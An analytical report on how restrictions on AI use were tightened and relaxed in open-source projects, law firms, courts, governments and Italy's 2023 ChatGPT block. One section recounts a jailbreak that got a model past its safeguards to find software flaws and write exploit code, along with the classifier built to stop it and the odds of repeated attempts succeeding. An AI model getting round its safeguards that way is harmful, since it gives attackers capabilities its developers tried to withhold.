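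AI can also help with the checking. QEMU's developers have tried using it to sort bug reports and send them to the right person, though Bennée writes that a human still has to assess each report in the end. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, now uses Meta's AI for code reviews. If such tools become reliable enough to reject bad patches without a person reading them, the main practical argument for limits will weaken.

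### Projects that kept or tightened their limits

Gentoo, another version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. It left room to reconsider if a tool appeared that raised none of these concerns. Better models help only with quality, so Gentoo's ban is much harder to loosen than QEMU's, which was meant to start strict and relax later. Debian's option 1 proposed a ban that borrowed from Gentoo's text, but it failed.

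GCC, a widely used set of programs that turn source code into runnable software, had an AI policy by the summer of 2026. Debian's option 7 names that policy as an inspiration. The option's argument is that the extra care AI output needs often falls unfairly on people who did not use the AI. OpenNET's headlines also report a ban on AI-generated code in OpenJDK, the open-source version of the Java programming language.

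Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 projects with AI bans in November 2026, including Redox, an operating system, and Servo, which displays web pages. The search company Meilisearch advertises AI features in its product but refuses AI-generated content in outside contributions. The rule, as worded, does not apply to the company's own employees, so it protects reviewers while the company loses little useful work.

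Stack Overflow's ban is older than any of these and has lasted, even though better models should have weakened the main reason for it, the error rate of AI answers. One explanation, based on the cost model, is that the site gains little by hosting AI answers, because readers can get them directly from a chatbot. Stack Overflow can still offer answers from people who have met the problem themselves. The volunteers who set the ban also checked the answers, so they had good reason to keep it.

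In the autumn of 2026, nyalldawson, a contributor to the mapping program QGIS, proposed in *Add QEP428* to replace the project's AI policy with a strict ban. Two other projects loosened their rules that autumn. Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up a computer, gave up its total ban in November and now aims to reduce AI-generated code while allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). The Linux kernel dropped its requirement to disclose AI-assisted code with a tag.

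### Two studies of project policies

For Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, the starting point was 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They searched the projects' guidelines for terms related to AI, read the matches and found 118 policies:

| What the policy does | Policies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
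| Welcomes AI | 60 | 51% |
| Permits AI without encouraging it | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages AI | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires human oversight | 88 | 74% |

Of the policies found, 78% allow AI, but the search found no policy for nearly nine in ten projects. The categories are also rough. "Discourages" covers both outright bans and the policy of Mastodon, the social network software, which says it does not generally encourage AI. The examples of required disclosure include the policy of Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, which only encourages disclosure.

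Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, looked more closely at the reasoning behind the rules of 67 prominent projects, as they stood in February 2026. They sorted the projects by their main way of thinking about AI:

- Forty projects accept AI under specific conditions, such as disclosure or a person who can explain the code.
- Fourteen treat some AI contributions as a risk that review cannot remove, for instance because nobody knows where the code came from.
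- Thirteen apply their ordinary standards of quality and do not much care which tool a contributor used.

Twenty-three of the projects mix two approaches. Of the 40 that accept AI on conditions, 43% still exclude it from something, such as unverified security reports. Yang and colleagues also found that maintainers complain most consistently about review. A leading contributor to Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, submitted 19,000 lines of code that he had generated with AI. More than 80 developers then signed a petition for a ban.

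Neither study can show whether rules have loosened over time, because each records policies at one point. A project that allows AI today may have banned it last year or may never have restricted it. Comparing totals from two years could also mislead. If 20 out of 100 projects ban AI in both years, there may have been no change, or ten projects may have lifted their bans while ten others adopted one. The share of projects with bans can also change when projects write their first policies, even if no project revises an existing one. Yang and colleagues chose their sample to cover the range of approaches and did not try to estimate how common each is.

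Data on project policies can go out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues cite QEMU as a leading example of the prohibitionist approach, but ten months after the date of their data, it had begun to accept AI-generated code. Many projects keep their rules in the same public version history as their code, so researchers could follow each policy from its first draft, much as Zhu did with AI developers' safety frameworks. They would also have to read the mailing lists, because the version history often doesn't include the reasons for a change.

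## Law firms and courts: the bans went, the liability stayed

In 2023 several law firms told their lawyers not to use ChatGPT, mainly to protect clients' confidential information. Three years later, large firms buy AI tools for their whole staff. American courts mostly did not restrict the tools and instead enforced a much older rule that the lawyer who signs a court filing must check it and answer for its mistakes. Some software projects now hold contributors responsible for AI-written code in a similar way, but a court can also fine or suspend the lawyer.

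### Firms that blocked or limited chatbots

Michael Best & Friedrich, an American firm, blocked ChatGPT at work after consulting clients and hearing from its insurers. Its AI officer, Sarah Alt, said in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law's AI Challenge Drives New Conversation About Training* (2023) that the firm did not think it could use public chatbots and still keep staff and clients safe. Many of its clients were worried about their data. Another firm, BakerHostetler, told its staff in early 2023 not to use language models with client data.

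Michael Best later bought AI tools and needed its lawyers to use them. Law360's *How Law Firms Turn AI Skeptics Into 'Champions'* describes how the firm picked outspoken, trusted staff to test products and then win over their colleagues. This may be consistent with the earlier ban, since a firm can keep blocking the public chatbot while it pays for a product whose supplier promises to protect client files.

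Hill Dickinson, an international law firm with more than a thousand employees, restricted staff access to AI tools in early 2025. Over seven days in January and February, it had detected more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT, more than 3,000 on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and almost 50,000 on the writing assistant Grammarly, according to BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*. The firm told staff that much of this use broke its AI policy and that they would now have to request access.

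Under that September 2024 policy, staff needed approval for a particular use, could not upload client information and had to check the answers. The firm denied that this was a ban, and the Law Gazette reported that the firm had approved requests in the previous six months. The Gazette also understood that the hits were individual prompts, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Staff had sent no client or internal files to the tools in the period the firm monitored. Hill Dickinson therefore acted because of the amount of unapproved use, without having found the leak it feared.

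The UK's data regulator criticised such bans, warning that they drive staff to use AI "under the radar". Business Post's *Top law firms tell staff to stop using ChatGPT in work* reports such use at Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish firm. Management knew that lawyers were discreetly using chatbots "across the firm", and a senior partner told them to stop and never to use chatbots in work for clients.

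### Firms that adopted AI early

Allen & Overy, one of the largest international firms, began testing Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. In February 2023 it announced that more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices would get access (Allen & Overy's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023)). By the end of the trial, about 3,500 lawyers had asked around 40,000 questions, or only about 11 each over roughly three months (the Law Society of Ireland's *Our AI platform is a game-changer* (2023)). Two years later, staff at Hill Dickinson, a much smaller firm, sent ChatGPT nearly as many prompts in total in a week, mostly without permission.

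The London firm Mishcon de Reya was advertising for a "GPT Legal Prompt Engineer" in early 2023. That October it introduced its own tools, deReyAI, which two-thirds of its lawyers have since used, according to the Law Society's *Adopting a hands-off approach to AI in law could have unintended consequences*. A firm with its own tools has more control over where client files go, so Mishcon could offer AI to its lawyers without having them use a public chatbot.

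Other large firms have followed. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology said they had used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. Firms chose which questions to answer, so some that avoid AI may have skipped this one. A firm's lawyers also may not all use its tools. In Law360's 2025 survey, just over half of lawyers had used generative AI for at least one task, up from 35% a year earlier. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which sells AI to lawyers.

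### Clients on both sides

Clients helped bring about the bans and later helped end them. A client can forbid its outside lawyers to use AI on its files, and a firm that ignores the instruction may lose the client. Client caution was one reason for the block at Michael Best. By 2026, Jeff Cody, the managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright, was telling Bloomberg Law that most clients expected lawyers to use AI, although clients in heavily regulated sectors or with very sensitive data had "different tolerances". A firm may therefore have to use AI for one client and avoid it for another.

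Clients who want AI also want to pay less. Suppose a firm charges $500 an hour and takes ten hours to review a contract, so the client pays $5,000. With AI the review takes four hours, and the bill falls to $2,000. A firm with no competitors might prefer not to use AI. But once a rival offers the review for $3,000, the firm has to match the price or lose the work. In the cost model, the firm's own gain from the tool (*U*) may be small or negative, while the business it would lose to rivals without it (*L*) is large. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DWT Expands Firmwide AI Capabilities with Harvey* (2026) cites clients' changing expectations and sets a target of 90% adoption.

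Firms also face pressure from lawyers who want the convenience of AI. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Bloomberg Law that he had never seen lawyers want a new technology so much. The firm's vetting and training were slowing adoption.

A firm that banned public chatbots to protect client data was justified in loosening the ban once it bought a tool that does protect the data. But the risk of errors remained. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that specialised legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better, but firms that allowed AI relied on lawyers to catch the errors rather than waiting for them to disappear.

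### What the courts did after *Mata v. Avianca*

Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that he fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

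Castel attached one of the false opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then briefly carried the false opinion's full text, with links to other invented cases.

Some judges began to require certificates about AI use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Later that year the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule for everyone who filed there. According to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), the rule would have made filers certify that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text, including citations and legal analysis.

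Many of the 13 public comments objected that lawyers already had to submit accurate information. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, made the same point in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers of this duty and added that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

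The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, took a similar line in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* says the opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to AI, including competence, confidentiality, supervision of staff and honesty towards courts. The opinion also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users and could disclose that information. The opinion is not binding, and Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* says the ABA expects some of its conclusions may change with the technology. The consent requirement is a likely candidate for change, since it depends on how a tool handles data.

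### Invented citations kept coming

The programmer Simon Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would put other lawyers off. By the time of Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 116 court decisions that dealt with false material from AI. By 10 October 2026 he had found 2,184 worldwide, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) sorted the American cases and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 and that lawyers were involved in 587. The cases with lawyers rose quickly:

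| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October.

These counts can't show whether lawyers have become more careless. Suppose 4% of 1,000 AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case in one year, and 1% of 10,000 do a few years later. The number of bad briefs would rise from 40 to 100 even though the error rate fell. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for false citations. But Charlotin can count only the errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

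The errors have also become harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In the opinion, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases and is "getting worse—not better". Less than two years earlier, the same court had decided that existing rules were enough. Elrod still did not call for an AI rule, and accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully.

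Several courts have since imposed more than a small fine. In June the Ninth Circuit, in the western United States, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and required certificates from their firm for two years. In September a federal judge removed a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A New York judge ended a case because of false citations and in October ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The largest American penalty in Charlotin's data is about $110,000, from Oregon, but the median is $3,000.

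### Why the duty lasted and lawyers still break it

A Nebraska case from December 2026 shows that a lawyer's duty to verify citations depends little on whether she used AI. The state's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court never established where the citations came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The court removed the citations and the arguments they supported, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. A journal editor enforcing a disclosure rule, by contrast, would have had to prove that she had used AI.

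The duty also falls on individual lawyers, who can be penalized for breaching it. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalize the firm, which already had rules on AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff.

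These features help explain why firms did not bring back their bans when the fines began. The fines raised *f*, the share of the harm that falls on the firm and its lawyers, which makes a ban more attractive in the simple cost model. But courts punish false citations, not the use of AI, so a firm can avoid the penalty by checking its filings, which costs much less than giving up the tool.

The duty may also have lasted because of who enforces it. A law firm that bans chatbots loses the hours they would save and perhaps some clients, but a judge loses neither by insisting on accurate citations. Judges also have to spend time searching for nonexistent cases when lawyers don't check their citations. So courts had little reason to relax the duty, however they had worded it. With the record so far, we can't separate this explanation from the one about wording, because the duty differs from the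 firms' bans in both respects.

A rule can stay in force without being obeyed. If a brief takes three hours to check properly and the lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour, the check costs $600. With a $3,000 penalty, skipping it saves money on average unless the chance of being penalized is above one in five. The risk of suspension or a ruined reputation makes skipping much less worthwhile, but many lawyers probably never do the calculation and trust the AI's answer because earlier ones were fine.

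Some lawyers may not realise they are using AI. In November 2026 a senior British prosecutor had to explain why she had cited an invented case to the High Court. According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. Blocking ChatGPT would not have prevented this, but looking up the case would have.

Better AI could make lawyers less careful. If one citation in five is false, a lawyer who checks a brief with 20 citations will almost certainly find a problem. If only one in 500 is false, about 24 briefs in 25 will have no false citations, and checking will seem like a waste of time. Under the ABA's opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, which leaves some room for lighter checks. But the opinion gives no error rate at which a lawyer may stop checking, and the lawyer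 who signs a brief is still responsible for any false citations in it.

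## Governments: bans on their own staff and limits on the strongest models

Governments limit which AI tools their own staff may use and which models companies may release. Much like law firms, they have loosened their staff bans since suppliers began offering versions that protect the data. Their limits on developers have changed less predictably. Many governments softened their language about AI risk in 2025, but in June 2026 an American administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone made one company withdraw its two strongest models.

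### Staff bans and secured versions

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one. In March 2024 House officials removed Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, from all House Windows devices and blocked it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the House's cybersecurity office thought Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The ban covered the commercial version, and officials said they would evaluate the government version Microsoft planned to release.

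In September 2025 House leaders announced that staff would get Copilot after all, with stronger legal and data protections. This looks like a justified revision, because the stated reason for the ban was concern about where the data went, and officials had said in advance what might change their minds. Copilot had also become more useful by then, but the ban had never depended on the quality of its answers.

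The US Space Force, the military branch that runs satellites, paused its staff's use of web-based generative AI in September 2023. Its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, cited data security risks but expected the technology to transform the service's work. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. The department had cleared the site for sensitive but unclassified information, which addressed much of the Space Force's concern about data security.

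Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also urged staff to use the site every day. This pressure came from the head of the department, whereas much of the pressure to allow AI at law firms came from lawyers and clients. A secure site doesn't prevent wrong answers, and staff who use AI daily will have more of them to catch.

Both staff bans created a problem that a supplier could solve, and solving it could win the supplier a large customer. Microsoft told Axios that it was preparing its government tools because government users have higher security requirements. A ban by a large enough buyer may therefore help bring about a safer product, which could lead the buyer to lift the ban.

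### Declarations that stopped mentioning safety

In the Lawfare article *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) traces the change in governments' language on AI through statements by the G7 group of large democracies. In 2023 the G7 asked developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2025 its leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Their main concerns in it were the load on power grids and the chance that some people would miss out on the technology.

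Other bodies changed in a similar way. Britain and South Korea had hosted summits on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, but the next summit, in Paris, focused on economic opportunity. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk to move faster.

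Donald Trump's return to the presidency explains part of this, but France changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the European Union's planned AI Act to general-purpose models, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could "kill Mistral". In the cost model, France now had a company that could lose business to foreign rivals (*L*). Kraus also points to lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI makes money and saves work.

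None of these causes is evidence that AI had become less dangerous, so to the extent that the declarations restricted anyone, their weakening was erosion. But the declarations were never binding, and counting uses of the word "safety" measures tone better than policy. American states continued to pass AI laws, and government institutes continued to test models.

The EU already had binding rules on AI, and in 2025 it moved to delay some of them. In the first half of the year the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Those rules had been due to take effect in August 2026. Under the proposal, they would take effect once technical standards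 for compliance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Late standards are a fair reason to delay the rules, but the concern that such systems can harm people's rights remains. A company can also prepare for a late standard more easily than an applicant can find out why the software rejected her. The Commission's proposal kept the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The delay therefore mainly affected rules that depend on how people use AI rather than on how capable a model is.

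### The American order of June 2026

The Trump administration had been among the strongest opponents of AI regulation. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order in response but abruptly postponed it in late May. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

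The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

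A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

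On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that applied export controls to both models. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, including its own employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

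In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that almost no developer could release a new model if governments applied this standard to everyone. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

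The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other agencies had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it.

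The legal basis was new as well. The department often uses such letters to tell chip makers that they need a licence to supply particular customers. But according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked which laws the department was relying on.

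### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

Lutnick granted the first exemption on 26 June, two weeks after the order. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports that losing the models had weakened American allies' cyber defences. So Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for users whom the government trusted and who had a great deal to lose without it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

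In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports them from a copy seen by Reuters:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

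The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. None of the three commitments, as reported, includes a figure that an outsider could check.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

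A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts protects less well against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account that keeps setting off alarms. Anthropic also expects the few requests that get through to yield too little detail to help an attacker.

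Whether lifting the order was a justified revision depends on what the government had feared. If it feared Amazon's particular technique, the new classifier mostly addresses that. If it feared that someone would eventually get past the safeguards another way, the worry remains, because Anthropic itself thinks no model can be completely resistant to jailbreaks. There may also have been little to fear, since Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code as Fable. If so, the order was a mistake, and the government was right to lift it whatever Anthropic had promised.

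Outsiders cannot tell which of these possibilities is right, because the government did not publish its risk assessment. Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times quote Lutnick's explanation that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which steps had persuaded officials. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic or from letters that journalists and lawyers have seen.

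Anthropic blames part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they take to use, and how easily someone could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A government that used such a scale would have a threshold it could publish, but a developer that helps write the scale may set that threshold too high.

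### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model in advance. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

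OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the "critical" threshold for hacking, the most dangerous level in OpenAI's safety framework. The government was stricter than OpenAI's published rule required, at least for a while.

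OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, ending a restriction that had lasted less than two weeks.

### A voluntary framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished its framework for future releases by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House later declined to produce key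 documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a developer that took part could also share its models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Critics on the left and the right regard the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request about GPT-5.6 as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Kessler strengthened their case when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

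This system's weakness is that it depends on threats with a doubtful legal basis. Another article in Just Security argues that a compulsory licence would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one without it. A company with enough money and patience might therefore refuse to cooperate and win. Most would probably rather wait two weeks than fight the government over a product launch, so the question may not reach a court soon.

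There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify secrecy about which models the rules cover and what developers must do. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But it worries that without published rules or court review, an administration could block one company's model while allowing the release of a favoured competitor's.

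### Why the limits tightened, then loosened so fast

In the cost model, a government has more reason than a company to restrict a dangerous model. It would bear a large share of the harm (*f*) from an attack on its country's power grids or banks, and it earns no revenue from the release. This may explain why an administration opposed to regulation acted within days of seeing Amazon's report. Officials who had dismissed general warnings about AI risk also now had unusually concrete evidence in the form of a list of software flaws.

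Another explanation is political. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes politics less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out that officials treated Anthropic more harshly. The government made its request to OpenAI before the company's launch, but gave Anthropic an order after its launch and an evening to comply.

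Pressure to loosen the controls built up just as quickly, because hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable. Customers, security specialists, allies and members of Congress complained within days. Restricting an unreleased model creates far less pressure, since nobody relies on the model yet. The government's request about GPT-5.6 came before release and caused less disruption, although it lasted nearly as long.

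### Public systems that governments cancelled

Some evidence points in the other direction. A study of Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States found 61 occasions when public bodies cancelled or paused automated decision systems, which help officials decide matters such as who receives a benefit. Some agencies stopped after a court case and others decided internally to stop. Criticism from civil society and oversight bodies often contributed.

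These agencies gave up tools they had already paid for and that presumably saved staff time. The cost model can explain this if lawsuits and protests made the agencies bear more of the harm. People who wrongly lose a benefit rarely have much power over the office that made the mistake, but a judge does. The study also stresses how much work and money it takes to challenge a system once an agency has started to use it.

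The number of cancelled systems, like the number of reversed bans, does not give a rate, and an agency that cancels one system may later buy a better one. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether agencies would give up today's more useful tools as readily.

Some of the objections would apply to those tools too. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the people affected could not find out how the system worked, a problem that greater accuracy would not have fixed.

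## What people do while a ban is in force: surveys and Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's block of ChatGPT offers an unusually good chance to find out how many people obey a ban, because ChatGPT became unavailable there at the end of March 2023 and returned four weeks later, while neighbouring countries kept it throughout. Several groups of economists have since compared what Italians and their neighbours did in those weeks.

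### The order and OpenAI's withdrawal

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

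According to Mondaq, Italy blocked ChatGPT because OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages, and because ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Only the false information would become less common as the model improved, so the ban was mostly not about unreliability.

The order applied to OpenAI, not its users. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply and blocked access from Italy in the meantime. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). Italians who found another way to reach ChatGPT were therefore not disobeying the Garante, which affects what the episode can show about bans at work.

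### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

After a meeting with OpenAI, the authority set out what the company had to do before the service could return. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave it until 30 April to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to Italian users before they signed up;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
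- let people correct or erase false information about themselves, and let them object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- ask users their age and turn minors away.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. By 30 September it had to have a system that kept out children under 13 and older minors who lacked a parent's consent.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had added a page for users and non-users about the personal data it used for training (Lewis Silkin, 2023). The Garante welcomed the changes and continued its investigation.

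By the test for erosion, lifting the block was mostly a justified revision, because the authority had published its conditions and each one addressed a stated concern. But some of the remedies were weak. The first age check relied on whatever age users typed in, and OpenAI could meet the condition about its legal basis for processing personal data by naming a different basis, which the authority kept the right to examine later.

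The Garante was also under pressure to lift the block. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, quote the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who wanted the service back as soon as possible so that Italy would not fall behind the rest of Europe. The Garante's published conditions do not address that argument.

### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the case to the breach of 20 March. The authority found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had not run the information campaign ordered in April 2023. The campaign was due after ChatGPT had come back, when the authority had less leverage.

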